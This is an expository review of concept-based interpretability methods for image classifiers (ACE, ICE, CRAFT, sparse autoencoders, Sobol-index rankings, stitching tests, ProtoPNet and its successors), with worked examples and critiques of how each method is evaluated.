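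Fel and colleagues criticise ICE for treating grass at the top of a picture and grass at the bottom as two concepts. It isn't obvious why ICE would do this, since each row of $A$ contains a cell's activations but not its position, so two cells with the same activations receive the same concepts wherever they are. The criticism could still be right if the network responds differently to grass near the upper edge, perhaps because of what usually surrounds it there. In that case, the split would come from the network, and an explanation should probably show it.

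### Factorising crops

CRAFT applies the factorisation to its random crops. For a convolutional network, CRAFT averages each crop's activations over all grid positions, so that each crop becomes a single row of $A$. It illustrates each concept with the crops that have the highest values in the corresponding column of $U$.

For a new picture, CRAFT holds $W$ fixed and finds the non-negative amount of each concept that best rebuilds the picture's activations. It could therefore describe the photograph of an astronaut using dirt and ski pants, two concepts it had learned from pictures of shovels. CRAFT then estimates each concept's importance from how much the model's output varies when these amounts change.

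The values in $U$ have no fixed scale. Doubling a concept vector and halving its amounts gives the same result, so an analyst can compare two crops on one concept but can't conclude that a crop with 3 units of blade and 2 of trunk is mostly blade. A crop with a high value for one concept may also contain others. In the chain-saw example, a crop with activations (3, 6, 3) would contain three units of each concept. It would come first in both rows, ahead of the crops that show only a blade or only a trunk. Someone who saw only the "blade" row might think the wood was part of the concept, and would have to compare the two rows to find out that it isn't.

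Finding the best $U$ and $W$ together is too hard to do exactly, so the program alternates between improving $U$ with $W$ fixed and improving $W$ with $U$ fixed. It reaches a solution that small changes can't improve, but that solution may not be the best one, and a run from a different starting point may produce different concepts. The analyst also has to choose the number of concepts in advance, as with ACE.

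### Splitting an unclear concept

Some of the concepts CRAFT finds make no sense to viewers. Fel and colleagues attribute this partly to the layer they are taken from. A classifier has to separate its classes by the final layer, so it pulls the activations of all images of a class towards each other. By then, it may have merged things it kept apart in earlier layers, such as a parachute's canopy and the sky behind it. ACE and ICE both require the analyst to choose one layer, and anything merged at that layer will come out as one concept.

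CRAFT therefore lets the analyst split an unclear concept at an earlier layer. It selects the 10% of crops with the highest amount of that concept and factorises their activations at the earlier layer. Suppose some crops in a "parachute" concept show fabric, some show ropes and some show a person hanging below. The second factorisation may separate these into three sub-concepts, and the analyst can repeat the procedure on any that are still unclear. In a test by Fel and colleagues, most participants thought that a crop fitted better with its sub-concept than with the original group.

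The split makes the parts easier to read, but it changes what they explain. If the network has merged fabric and ropes by the later layer, then the original, confusing concept describes that layer accurately, and the sub-concepts describe an earlier stage of the computation. A viewer who sees only the sub-concepts could believe that the network still distinguishes fabric from ropes when it assigns a label. The 10% cut-off also means that the sub-concepts come only from crops where the original concept is strongly present, so they leave out anything that appears mainly in its weaker examples.

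### Sparse autoencoders on image patches

ACE, ICE and CRAFT look for concepts one class at a time and usually return a few dozen at most. A sparse autoencoder, a small network trained on the activations of a larger one, learns thousands of concepts from all kinds of images at once. *The Independence Prior of SAEs Fragments Visual Concepts* (Mencattini, Nikolaou and colleagues, 2026) calls sparse autoencoders the standard tool for extracting interpretable concepts from large pretrained models.

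The experiments used DINOv2, a vision transformer trained on unlabelled photographs. It divides a picture of 224 by 224 pixels into a grid of 16 by 16 patches, and its final layer computes 768 numbers for each of the 256 patches. The autoencoder's encoder converts these 768 numbers into a code with 3,072 entries, almost all of them zero. In the variant called TopK, the encoder keeps the 16 largest entries and sets the rest to zero. The decoder then approximates the original 768 numbers by adding up the 16 corresponding learned vectors, each multiplied by its entry in the code. Training adjusts the encoder and decoder to make the approximation as close as possible to the original.

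In the factorisation, the codes are the rows of $U$ and the learned vectors make up $W$. There are more concept vectors than activations, so the autoencoder could rebuild every patch perfectly if it could use all of them. With a limit of 16 per patch, it has to learn vectors that are each useful for a particular kind of patch. Researchers call these vectors features and say that a feature fires on a patch when its entry in the code is above zero.

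The autoencoder learns its features without labels, so the analyst usually interprets each feature by looking at the patches that activate it most strongly. If those patches show ceilings, for example, they suggest that the feature represents ceilings. As with other grids, though, a patch's activations may also reflect other parts of the image.

A map of where a feature fires is less tidy than the row of its strongest patches. Mencattini and colleagues found that a feature for ceilings, water or grass often has holes in its map, and that different features fire on neighbouring patches of the same surface. They cite four other papers from 2024 to 2026 in support. A viewer who sees only the strongest patches won't notice this fragmentation, because each patch shows the right surface.

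Mencattini and colleagues blame part of the problem on the quantity that training minimises. For patches with activations $h_i$, codes $z_i$ and a matrix $D$ of learned vectors, it has the form

$$\sum_i \left[ \lVert h_i - z_i D \rVert^2 + \lambda R(z_i) \right]$$

where $R$ is a penalty that keeps the codes sparse and $\lambda$ sets its strength. Each patch contributes its own term, and no term compares a patch with its neighbours. If someone shuffled the patches of every picture like a pack of cards, the total would stay the same. In statistical terms, the formula treats the concepts in one patch as independent of those in the next. Real pictures aren't like that, because a patch of ceiling usually has more ceiling next to it. Mencattini and colleagues confirmed that DINOv2's activations keep this structure: a patch's true neighbours predict its activations better than randomly chosen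 patches from the same picture do.

Spatial-SAE splits each patch's code into a smooth part and a local part. It predicts the smooth part from up to twelve nearby patches, excluding the patch itself. The local part then accounts for what is left, such as edges and small objects. Training also penalises differences between the smooth codes of neighbouring patches. In the TopK version, 14 of the 16 features belong to the smooth part.

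To measure fragmentation, they used photographs in which people had labelled every pixel. For each label, they picked the feature that matched it best and computed an F1 score:

$$F_1 = \frac{2\,TP}{2\,TP + FP + FN}$$

$TP$ is the number of patches with the label on which the feature fires, $FP$ the number without the label on which it fires, and $FN$ the number with the label on which it doesn't. If a sofa covers 20 patches and the feature fires on 10 of them and nowhere else, the score is 20/30, or 0.67. Each score was divided by that of a simple classifier trained with the labels, to allow for classes that are hard to read from DINOv2's activations. On average, the best features of a standard TopK autoencoder reached 57.5% of the classifier's score, and those of Spatial-SAE reached 65.4%. The three other variants gained between 4.4 and 5.0 percentage points.

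"Region coherence" is 100 times the difference between the average similarity of the codes for two patches in the same labelled region and that for two patches the same distance apart in different regions. It rose from 15.5 to 25.9. This figure is hard to interpret by itself, because smoothing raises it almost automatically. In one experiment, a very strong smoothing penalty raised coherence by another 16 points while the F1 measure fell by 43.

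The gains have a price. The share of the variation in DINOv2's activations that the autoencoder can rebuild, known as $R^2$, dropped from 70.4% to 52.4%. Mencattini and colleagues also varied the number of features allowed per patch, and their results for TopK show how the two measures trade off:

| Features per patch | Standard: variation rebuilt | Standard: F1 measure | Spatial-SAE: variation rebuilt | Spatial-SAE: F1 measure |
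|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 61.1% | 58.0% | 45.1% | 67.0% |
| 16 | 70.4% | 57.5% | 52.4% | 65.4% |
| 64 | 83.3% | 52.6% | 61.1% | 61.0% |
| 256 | 91.2% | 48.0% | 69.1% | 57.3% |

Spatial-SAE has the higher F1 score in every row. But a standard autoencoder with 8 features per patch and Spatial-SAE with 64 reconstruct the same share of the activations, and their scores are 58.0% and 61.0%, a difference within the variation between training runs. Much of the improvement therefore seems to come from reconstructing the activations less accurately.

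Whether that trade-off is worthwhile depends on what the missing part contains. Mencattini and colleagues argue that accurate rebuilding is the wrong goal, because an autoencoder can achieve it with features that each mix several concepts. Their tests on artificial data, where they knew the true concepts, support this. Spatial-SAE recovered those concepts better in about 96% of comparisons, although three of the four variants rebuilt the data less accurately. However, they had designed the data to contain smooth regions and small local spots, which suits their method.

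For real photographs, nobody knows the true concepts, and the F1 measure uses regions drawn by people. DINOv2 may represent the middle of a ceiling differently from the strip along the wall. If so, a "ceiling" feature with a gap at the edge would describe the model correctly, while one that covers the whole ceiling would describe the annotators' labels rather than the model.

### Why the strongest examples look purest

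Most of these displays show a concept at its strongest. CRAFT shows the crops that contain the most of the concept, ICE shows the photographs with the highest scores, and users of sparse autoencoders show the patches with the highest activations. ACE picks its three segments at random, but only from the 40 closest to the centre. Such displays are a sensible way to find out what a concept is mainly about, but they are poor at showing what else belongs to it.

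Suppose a feature fires on 1,000 patches. The 50 strongest, with an activation of about 10, all show cat ears. The other 950 have an activation of about 1, and they include 450 ears and 500 roof corners, leaves and other pointed things. A viewer who sees only the top seven patches will call it an ear feature, although half of the patches it fires on contain no ear. Each weak activation matters less to the network than a strong one, but there are so many that the patches without ears still account for about a third of the feature's total activation.

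This kind of selection affects evaluations as well as displays. Zhang and colleagues asked participants to match photographs taken from the 10% that activated the concept most. They had a good reason, since a concept such as "tail" may be absent from a photograph of a dog's head. But the 74% success rate therefore applies only to strong examples, and participants might have done much worse with photographs from the middle of the range.

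The evaluation by Mencattini and colleagues combines both approaches. For each feature, a language model, Claude Haiku 4.5, rated from 1 to 10 how consistently the highlighted regions showed the same thing in the seven photographs with the highest total activation. Spatial-SAE received higher ratings than the standard autoencoders for all four variants. But the rating covers only those seven photographs, not how the feature behaves in others. Ranking by total activation also favours pictures in which the concept covers a large area, so a feature that activates on both skies and blue cups may appear to respond only to skies.

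The F1 measure counts every patch on which a feature fires, however weakly, so it detects the holes in the ceiling. It still misses some impurities, because Mencattini and colleagues computed it for each label only on photographs that contain that label. If a sofa feature also fires on clouds, the clouds lower its score only when they appear in the same photograph as a sofa. To find such cases, an analyst could take all the patches on which the feature fires, sample randomly from several ranges of activation strength, and show the samples next to the strongest patches.

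## How to test whether the parts shown drive the prediction

A set of parts can look like a concept even when the network has learned nothing. Fel and colleagues ran CRAFT on a ResNet50 with random weights, and the concepts it returned for "chain saw" grouped crops mainly by colour. A row of green crops looks coherent, but this network can't recognise a chain saw. The concepts from the trained network looked very different, so CRAFT's output does depend on what a network has learned. Even so, a trained network may represent a concept without using it for the label, as with the asphalt under police vans. To find out which concepts it uses, an analyst has to change the parts and see whether the prediction changes.

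### Removing and adding concepts

ACE bases its ranking of concepts on very small steps in activation space. Ghorbani and colleagues checked that ranking by making much larger changes. They took 1,000 photographs from ImageNet's validation set, which the network had not trained on, all from the 100 classes for which ACE had found concepts. They cut each photograph into segments as before and assigned each segment to the concept whose examples it most resembled. Then they removed the concepts one at a time, from the highest-ranked down, and recorded how often the classifier was still right. In a second test, they added the concepts in the same order.

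With only the top five concepts present, accuracy came within 80% of its original level. This presumably means that a classifier correct on 75% of the whole photographs would be correct on about 60% of the reduced ones. Removing the top five made the classifier misclassify more than 80% of the photographs it had previously classified correctly. ACE had learned these concepts from 50 other photographs per class, so the result also shows that the concepts apply to new pictures.

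Adding concepts shows whether they are enough for the label, and removing them shows whether the classifier still predicts the label without them. Suppose a classifier can recognise a zebra from either its stripes or its mane. Removing the stripes first changes nothing because the mane is still there, but then removing the mane makes the prediction fail. An analyst who judges each concept's importance by how much removing it worsens the prediction would conclude that only the mane matters. If the analyst had removed the mane first, they would have concluded that only the stripes matter.

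The area removed can also affect the result. Ghorbani and colleagues also removed concepts in random order and in reverse order, which controls for the number of concepts removed but not for how much of the picture they cover. In a photograph of a police van, the top five concepts may cover most of the van, while five others may cover a strip of sky and some road. Blanking out most of the van would probably make any classifier fail, whichever details of the van it used. A stricter test would remove the same area each time.

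The filling artefacts that affect ACE's isolated segments also affect this test of the explanation. The classifier may fail because of the holes rather than because the removed content is missing. It may instead recognise the object from the outline of a hole, which would make a concept seem less important than it is.

Even so, the test is useful because it doesn't rely on the same calculation as the TCAV score. Some of ACE's rankings are surprising and would be hard to believe from a row of segments alone. For "basketball", the most important concept was the players' jerseys rather than the ball. Ghorbani and colleagues found a jersey in 48 of 50 training photographs of the class, so a network could do well in training by relying on jerseys. They also report that the few clusters that made no sense to people did not rank in the top five for any of the 100 classes. If the scores are right,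 a viewer can ignore those clusters and miss little of what drives the prediction.

### Changing concepts inside the network

CRAFT describes activations as a sum of concepts, so an analyst can remove a concept without blanking out part of the image. To remove a concept such as "blade", the analyst sets its amount to zero, rebuilds the activations from the remaining concepts, and runs the rest of the network on them.

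Fel and colleagues use a more thorough version of this to rank concepts. For each concept $i$ they draw a random number $M_i$ between 0 and 1, called a mask, and multiply the amount of the concept by it. If a crop contains 3 units of blade and 2 of trunk, the masks 0.5 and 1 leave 1.5 units of blade and 2 of trunk. The rest of the network, $h$, then computes the output from the rebuilt activations:

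$$Y = h\left((U \odot M)\, W^\top\right)$$

The symbol $\odot$ means that each amount is multiplied by its own mask. After many draws, the analyst can work out how much of the variation in $Y$ is due to each concept. The measure is the total Sobol index, which comes from a branch of statistics called sensitivity analysis:

$$S_i^T = \frac{\mathbb{E}_{M_{\sim i}}\left[\mathbb{V}_{M_i}\left(Y \mid M_{\sim i}\right)\right]}{\mathbb{V}(Y)}$$

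Here $M_{\sim i}$ stands for all the masks except the one for concept $i$, $\mathbb{V}$ for variance and $\mathbb{E}$ for the average. The formula gives the variance of the output when only $M_i$ varies, averaged over all settings of the other masks and divided by the total variance of the output.

Suppose there are two concepts and the output is $3M_1 + M_2$, where $M_1$ and $M_2$ are drawn independently and evenly from 0 to 1. Each has a variance of 1/12, so the first term contributes 9/12 to the output's variance and the second contributes 1/12. The indices are their shares of the total, 0.9 and 0.1. The first concept's effect on the output is three times as large as the second's, but its index is nine times as large because variance grows with the square of the effect. The indices are therefore better for ranking concepts than for judging how much more one matters than another.

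The word "total" means that an index also counts the effects a concept has jointly with others. If the output is $M_1 \times M_2$, so that neither concept has an effect without the other, both indices are 4/7, or about 0.57. They sum to more than 1 because each includes the shared effect. Counting the shared effect in both indices avoids the problem with the zebra's mane and stripes, where the credit depended on the order of removal.

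Fel and colleagues prefer this to the TCAV score because a derivative describes only the effect of tiny changes to the original activations, and derivatives in neural networks are noisy, especially in layers far from the output. A derivative can also understate the importance of an abundant concept. If a zebra has so many stripes that one more makes no difference, the derivative is close to zero, even though removing all the stripes might change the label.

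To compare the two rankings, they added and removed concepts in the rebuilt activations of more than 100,000 ImageNet pictures and repeated the experiment five times. The model's output rose faster when they added concepts in order of Sobol index than in order of TCAV score, and it fell faster when they removed them in that order. This also held when they replaced CRAFT's factorisation with three other ways of finding concepts. However, the Sobol index measures the effect of shrinking concepts, which is almost the same operation as the test, where concepts are shrunk to zero. It would be surprising if the Sobol ranking had done worse than the TCAV ranking, which is based on derivatives.

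The index also does not show whether a concept raises or lowers the output. An output of $3M_1 - M_2$ gives the same 0.9 and 0.1 as before, although the second concept now lowers the label's score. The masks are drawn independently, so many draws produce combinations that may never occur in photographs, such as a dog's fur at full strength with no trace of its head. The test starts from rebuilt activations, so it does not measure the effect of anything the factorisation missed.

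One way to avoid that last problem is to build a network that has to use its concepts. Hong, Kim and colleagues (2024), in *Bi-ICE*, replaced the final layer of existing image classifiers with a module that contains a fixed number of concept vectors. The vectors compete for the patches of the picture, and the module then replaces each patch's activations with a weighted mixture of concepts. The score for class $n$ is a plain sum over the $K$ concepts:

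$$\text{score}_n = \sum_{k=1}^{K} a_k \, w_{k,n}$$

where $a_k$ is the average amount of concept $k$ across the patches and $w_{k,n}$ is the support that the concept gives to the class. Nothing reaches the score except through the concepts. The constraint costs little accuracy. On ImageNet, ResNet50 was right 76.1% of the time with an ordinary final layer and 75.9% with the module.

Hong and colleagues then trained the module on 50 classes of birds with 20 unlabeled concepts. Adding concepts in order of importance raised accuracy faster than adding them in random order, and removing them in that order lowered it faster. The gap widened when training put more pressure on the module to use few concepts at a time. The test is fairly easy to pass, because the scores depend only on the concepts and the order of importance was compared only with a random order. It confirms that a few concepts account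 for most of the accuracy, but it doesn't show that a viewer would understand them. It also applies to a classifier trained with the module rather than to the analyst's original classifier.

### Stitching parts together

If the parts shown account for a label, a picture made up of nothing else should receive that label. For each of their 100 classes, Ghorbani and colleagues made 100 such pictures by placing examples of the four most important concepts at random positions on a blank canvas. The network classified more than 80% of the pictures correctly for 20 classes, and more than 40% for over half of the classes. A random guess among ImageNet's 1,000 classes would be right 0.1% of the time. For example, the network labelled scattered pieces of zebra skin "zebra" and scattered jerseys "basketball".

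Failures are harder to interpret. In the classes with low scores, the network may need the parts in their proper places, it may need something outside the top four concepts, or the blank canvas may have disrupted its prediction. Some of the successes may also be weaker evidence than they seem. ACE's largest segments can contain almost all of a small object, and if one segment is enough for the network to predict "lionfish", the other three add nothing.

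Herdt and Otero Baguer (2025), in *Concept Based Explanations and Class Contrasting*, deal with that problem by using only crops that the network assigns to other classes. They first find four concepts for a class by factorising activations from a late layer, after giving more weight to positions that contributed to the class score and dropping those that lowered it. They then divide every training photograph into nine crops and search the resulting 11.5 million for the best match to each concept. They stack the four matches vertically and run the resulting image through the network. This avoids a blank canvas, but a tall strip with three seams still differs from a normal photograph.

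ResNet50 gave the strip the intended label for 996 of the 1,000 classes when any crop was allowed, and for 911 when crops that already had that label were excluded. Two other networks, each tested on 100 classes, both reached 86% with those crops excluded. For "basketball", the network labelled the four crops individually as a jack-o'-lantern, a volleyball, another volleyball and a horizontal bar, but labelled the strip as a basketball with a confidence of 0.96. With only two of the crops, which showed a numbered jersey and feet on the floor of a sports hall, the confidence was 0.87.

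It may seem that the network must have combined the crops in some clever way, but simple averaging could produce the same result. After its last convolutional layer, ResNet50 averages the activations over all positions and computes every class score as a weighted sum of those averages. If the crops didn't affect each other across the seams, the score of the strip would simply be the average of the four crops' scores. Here is an example with invented numbers:

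| | Basketball | Jack-o'-lantern | Volleyball | Horizontal bar |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crop 1 | 8 | 10 | 2 | 0 |
| Crop 2 | 8 | 0 | 10 | 2 |
| Crop 3 | 8 | 0 | 9 | 2 |
| Crop 4 | 8 | 0 | 3 | 10 |
| Average | 8 | 2.5 | 6 | 3.5 |

"Basketball" ranks second in every crop but first in the average, because the other labels vary from crop to crop. A part can therefore matter to a label even if the network would never give that label to the part alone. Someone who looks at the crops one by one, or checks the network's label for each, could easily miss this.

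The figure of 911 is a count of classes, with one strip for each, while Ghorbani and colleagues' percentages come from 100 random arrangements per class, so the two aren't comparable. The crops are also the best matches out of millions, so an ordinary picture of a jersey might contribute much less to a "basketball" prediction than the one the search found.

Herdt and Otero Baguer ran the same test with concepts from CRAFT, which did slightly worse. CRAFT's average also fell when they used more than six concepts. They suggest that CRAFT describes everything in the activations, including things that don't support the class, whereas their method filters those out before it looks for concepts. If they are right, the additional crops showed things the network represents but doesn't use for the label.

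They recommend discarding an explanation if its strip gets the wrong label. This happened with the Alaskan malamute, a sled dog that looks much like a Siberian husky. In one of the networks, the four crops for "malamute" gave it a probability of 0.26 and "husky" 0.42. The researchers therefore looked for concepts that separate the two breeds, and three of the four new concepts showed grass. To check whether grass really mattered, they pasted a patch of it into the lower right corner of 128 training pictures that the network had labelled as huskies, and did the same with a black patch and with crops for two of the other concepts. These were the average probabilities:

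| Pasted into the corner | Husky | Malamute |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.165 | 0.080 |
| Black patch | 0.143 | 0.071 |
| Grass | 0.117 | 0.100 |
| Malamute's tail | 0.162 | 0.155 |
| Malamute's head | 0.444 | 0.325 |

The black patch serves as a control, because any patch hides part of the picture. It lowered both probabilities slightly, whereas the grass lowered "husky" further and raised "malamute". The network seems to associate grass with malamutes, but the effect is small, far smaller than a viewer might expect from three rows of grass. The head had the largest effect on "malamute" and an even larger one on "husky", so it explains well why the network recognizes a sled dog but poorly why it predicts a malamute.

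### Parts without their arrangement

Brendel and Bethge (2019) had already shown that a classifier can do without arrangement altogether. In *Approximating CNNs with Bag-of-local-Features Models Works Surprisingly Well on ImageNet*, they introduced BagNets, which score each small patch of a picture separately and then average the results. If $s_k(p)$ is the score that patch $p$ gives to class $k$, and the picture $x$ has $P$ patches, then

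$$\text{score}_k(x) = \frac{1}{P}\sum_{p=1}^{P} s_k(p)$$

The formula does not include the patches' positions, so shuffling the patches would not change the score. For such a network, a set of patches with their scores is a complete explanation, provided that the set includes every patch that affects the score.

An ordinary convolutional network isn't limited in this way, since its later layers combine information from large areas. Ghorbani and colleagues see their stitched pictures as a sign that such networks still behave somewhat like BagNets. They connect this with evidence that networks trained on ImageNet rely heavily on texture, which stays the same when a patch of zebra skin is moved to another part of the image.

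A network that can classify an image from scrambled parts may still use their arrangement in normal photographs. For example, it could give a high zebra score to stripes alone and a higher one to stripes on a four-legged body. To measure what arrangement adds, an analyst would have to show the network the same parts in their original positions and scrambled, with the same amount of blank space around them. Ghorbani and colleagues came close to this comparison. Their addition test leaves the segments in place and their stitching test moves them, but the results can't be subtracted from each other because the first test used five concepts and the second used four, on different pictures.

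Both stitching tests also used convolutional networks, which Herdt and Otero Baguer list as a limitation of their test. Vision transformers usually receive information about each patch's position, and their layers can relate any patch to any other. They may tolerate scrambling just as well, but results from ResNet50 and Inception-V3 don't show whether they do.

A viewer who sees an eye, a muzzle and an ear in a row of parts will tend to picture a face, and may assume that the network's prediction requires one too. But the row would look the same if the network scored the image just as highly with the ear below the muzzle, so whether the prediction depends on the arrangement has to be tested separately.

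### Making irrelevant concepts look important

The tests so far assume that the examples of a concept are what they appear to be. Brown and Kvinge (2023), in *Making Corgis Important for Honeycomb Classification*, showed that tampering with the examples can make TCAV produce almost any result.

One attack on TCAV started with pictures of corgis, a dog breed that has nothing to do with honeycomb. It averaged the network's activations at one layer across pictures of honeycombed textures, then changed the pixels of each corgi picture to move its activations towards that average. No pixel could change by more than 8 steps on the 0 to 255 scale, so the pictures still looked like corgis. The concept vector that TCAV learned from them pointed largely towards honeycomb, and "corgi" received a higher score for the class "honeycomb" in every layer tested. The attack also worked for dumbbells and for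 bubbly textures.

An attack can also make a concept look less important than it is. Brown and Kvinge moved the activations of scaly textures towards the average activations of unrelated pictures, after which scales seemed much less important for recognising snakes. The effect varied by class and layer, and for green snakes it was marginal in one layer. The attacker doesn't need access to the network under study. Altered pictures of stripes made with one network also hid the importance of stripes for zebras in two others, one of them a vision transformer.

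TCAV's significance test is unlikely to detect this, because the altered pictures pull the vector in the same direction whichever random photographs the analyst uses. In their main experiments, Brown and Kvinge used a version of the score that also reflects the derivative's size. They repeated the calculation with 70 sets of random photographs and still found clear differences.

Few analysts face deliberate attacks, but Brown and Kvinge found that random noise in the concept pictures also shifted the scores. They suspect that ordinary differences between the concept pictures and the network's training data could do the same. That would be a problem for ACE, whose concept pictures are segments on a grey background. Brown and Kvinge didn't attack ACE, but it relies on TCAV, so it probably shares the weakness. CRAFT doesn't use TCAV's vectors, so it would need a different attack.

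The attack does not change the classifier. The score is correct in a sense, because the altered vector stands for something that matters to "honeycomb". But the label "corgi" is wrong, and the pictures that seem to justify it are misleading. An analyst could test the label by pasting an unaltered corgi into photographs of honeycomb, with a blank patch of the same size as a control. The classifier's score for "honeycomb" would probably not go up.

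## Networks that classify by comparing parts with stored patches

A part-prototype network stores prototypes, each of which stands for a patch of a training photograph, and scores each class by how closely parts of a new picture match the prototypes. The comparisons that the viewer sees are therefore the ones that produced the score. An analyst who explains a classifier with ACE or CRAFT has to check afterwards whether the parts shown drive the prediction, because the classifier computed its score without comparing anything to them.

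*This Looks Like That* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2018) introduced ProtoPNet (prototypical part network), which most later designs build on. Some of the same researchers had earlier built a network that compared whole images with whole-image prototypes. To display its prototypes, that network needed a decoder, an extra network that turns activations back into pictures, but the decoder failed to produce realistic pictures of natural scenes. ProtoPNet uses prototypes for parts, which allow finer comparisons because a bird's head can match one prototype and its wing another, and it can display them without a decoder.

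### From the grid to a score

ProtoPNet starts with the layers of an ordinary convolutional network. They turn a picture of 224 by 224 pixels into a grid of 7 by 7 cells, each with a vector of 128, 256 or 512 activations. A prototype is a vector of the same length. In the main experiment, the network classified birds into 200 species and had ten prototypes for each, or 2,000 in total.

The network computes the squared distance between each prototype $p_j$ and the activations $z$ of each cell, which means subtracting one vector from the other, squaring the differences and adding them up. It then converts this distance into a similarity:

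$$d^2 = \lVert z - p_j \rVert^2, \qquad \text{similarity} = \log\left(\frac{d^2 + 1}{d^2 + \varepsilon}\right)$$

The small constant $\varepsilon$ prevents division by zero. If it is 0.0001, a perfect match gives a similarity of 9.21, a squared distance of 0.1 gives 2.40, and a squared distance of 1 gives 0.69. Near-perfect matches therefore count much more than weaker ones. One match at a squared distance of 0.001 scores 6.81, which is more than the combined score of nine matches at a squared distance of 1.

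Each prototype now has 49 similarities, one per cell, and the network keeps only the highest, $g_j$. The score for class $k$ is a weighted sum over all prototypes:

$$\text{score}_k = \sum_j w_{k,j} \, g_j$$

Suppose a network knows only cardinals and blue jays and has two prototypes for each. A prototype has a weight of 1 for its own class and 0 for the other. For a photograph of a cardinal, the closest cells might give these values:

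| Prototype | Smallest squared distance | Similarity | Counts towards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cardinal's crest | 0.1 | 2.40 | Cardinal |
| Cardinal's wing | 1 | 0.69 | Cardinal |
| Blue jay's crest | 2 | 0.41 | Blue jay |
| Blue jay's wing | 4 | 0.22 | Blue jay |

The cardinal gets 3.09 points and the blue jay 0.63. The network's last step converts these scores into probabilities of 92% and 8%. The viewer sees each stored patch next to the matching patch of the new picture, with their similarity and the weight. In one of Chen and colleagues' examples, a red-bellied woodpecker's head matched a stored head with a similarity of 6.499, and its wing matched a stored wing with 4.392.

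Keeping only the highest similarity discards those of the other 48 cells. *This looks like what?* (Elhadri, Michalski and colleagues, 2025), a review of part-prototype networks, points out that these networks can't count how often a prototype occurs and don't capture how the matched parts relate to each other. As with BagNets, the score doesn't account for how the parts are arranged.

### Turning prototypes into patches

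Training has three stages. The first adjusts the convolutional layers and the prototypes together to reduce classification errors and two other quantities. One is small when every training picture has at least one cell close to a prototype of its own class, and the other is small when the picture's cells are far from the prototypes of all other classes. The weights from prototypes to classes are fixed during this stage, at 1 for a prototype's own class and −0.5 for the others. A cardinal prototype that also matches blue jays therefore makes classification worse, so training pushes it towards something that only cardinals have.

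At the end of this stage, a prototype is a list of numbers that needn't match any photograph, so there is nothing to show. The second stage replaces each prototype with the activations of the nearest cell from any training picture of the same class. The network can then display the part of the photograph that those activations came from. To draw it, Chen and colleagues enlarge the grid of similarities to the size of the photograph and cut out the smallest rectangle that contains the 5% of pixels with the highest similarity. This step can put the rectangle in the wrong place.

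Moving the prototypes can change predictions, and Chen and colleagues prove a limit on how much. If the prototypes move only a little and some further conditions hold, no class's score gets worse for the correct prediction by more than

$$\Delta_{\max} = m' \log\big((1+\delta)(2-\delta)\big)$$

where $m'$ is the number of prototypes per class and $\delta$ is a number between 0 and 1 that depends on how far they move. The prediction stays the same if the winning class leads by at least $2\Delta_{\max}$. The product inside the logarithm is always greater than 2, so with ten prototypes per class the required lead is at least 14 points. The theorem protects confident predictions but has nothing to offer for close ones.

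The third stage adjusts only the weights, pushing those that link a prototype to other classes towards zero. This makes the network rely less on reasoning such as "this is a blue jay because it doesn't look like a cardinal".

Chen and colleagues compared ProtoPNet with the same networks without prototypes, on photographs cropped to the bird:

| Underlying network | Without prototypes | With prototypes |
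|---|---|---|
| VGG16 | 74.6% | 76.1% |
| VGG19 | 75.1% | 78.0% |
| ResNet34 | 82.3% | 79.2% |
| ResNet152 | 81.5% | 78.0% |
| DenseNet121 | 80.5% | 80.2% |
| DenseNet161 | 82.2% | 80.1% |

The prototypes improved accuracy for the two VGG networks and lowered it by at most 3.5 percentage points for the other four. Adding up the scores of three ProtoPNets raised accuracy to 84.8%, close to the best classifiers of the time, but the combination has 6,000 prototypes. Accuracy was lower on full photographs, where three separate networks reached between 72.7% and 75.7% and their combination reached 80.8%.

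A viewer can inspect only the last part of this calculation. They can check that the crest contributed 2.40 points, but the layers that turn pixels into activations are as opaque as in any other network. The viewer can therefore see that the network treats two patches as similar, but not why.

### Which property of the patch matters

*This Looks Like That, Because ... Explaining Prototypes for Interpretable Image Recognition* measures how much each visual property contributes to a match between part of an image and a prototype. Nauta and colleagues altered one property of a photograph at a time by changing its hue, saturation or contrast, warping it to change shapes, or smoothing it to remove texture. The importance of a property for a match is the resulting drop in similarity, measured at the same place in the picture. If a head matches a prototype with a similarity of 4 and the similarity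 falls to 3 after a change of hue, hue has an importance of 1.

To describe a prototype in general, they average these drops over all training photographs and give more weight to photographs that match it well:

$$\phi_{\text{global}}^{i,j} = \frac{\sum_k \left(g_{j,k} - \hat{g}_{i,j,k}\right) g_{j,k}}{\sum_k g_{j,k}}$$

Here $g_{j,k}$ is the similarity between prototype $j$ and photograph $k$, and $\hat{g}_{i,j,k}$ is the similarity after property $i$ has changed. The weighting matters because most photographs don't contain the part. If the similarity falls from 4 to 3 in one photograph and stays at 1 in another, the plain average of the falls is 0.5 but the weighted average is 0.8.

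The method corrected some natural misreadings of prototypes. One prototype shows a webbed foot, so a viewer would probably think of water birds, but the scores indicated that hue mattered a lot and shape very little. In the test pictures from other species that matched it best, the birds had red feet. Another prototype shows a red eye, but hue mattered little, and the best matches were birds with dark and light stripes around the eye. Four prototypes of the white pelican looked nearly the same to a person, but one depended mostly on shape and contrast, two on hue and one on texture.

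Nauta and colleagues had no independent record of what the network used, so they checked their scores against such pictures. They did not test whether the scores help people. They report that scores from training and test photographs don't differ significantly, but the p-values they give are tiny, which would normally mean the scores do differ.

The changes limit what the scores can show. Nauta and colleagues adjusted the strength of each change so that all five moved the network's activations by the same amount on average. It is therefore fair to say that one prototype depends more on hue than another does, but hard to say whether the network as a whole is more sensitive to hue than to shape, because the adjustment evens out that difference. The five properties also overlap, since smoothing away texture can blur an outline. And a score for "texture" doesn't identify which texture the prototype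 depends on.

### Several patches for one prototype

Another way to narrow down the meaning of a patch is to show other patches that the network treats as equivalent. *This Looks Like Those* (Ma, Zhao and colleagues, 2023) presents ProtoConcepts, in which a prototype is a ball in activation space, with a centre and a radius, instead of a single point. Every patch inside the ball gets the same similarity, while the similarity of patches outside it depends on their distance to the centre, as in ProtoPNet. For example, if the edge of the ball lies at a squared distance of 0.5 from the centre, patches at 0.1 and 0.3 both get 1.10 points.

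The network displays the training patches that fall inside the ball, so it doesn't need to move the prototype to a training patch. The row of patches has an advantage over the rows from ACE or CRAFT. If one ball contains a red throat and a grey one, the viewer knows that this difference doesn't affect the score, because the formula gives both patches the same value.

Ma and colleagues found such a case with the male ruby-throated hummingbird. ProtoPNet matched the bird's throat to a single stored patch with a red throat, and anyone who knows the species would assume the red was what mattered. The corresponding ball in ProtoConcepts also held patches with grey throats. The patches in the ball shared a grey head and the transition to a white breast. Because the two networks were trained separately, the second can't prove what the first used, but it shows how easily a single patch suggests the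 wrong property.

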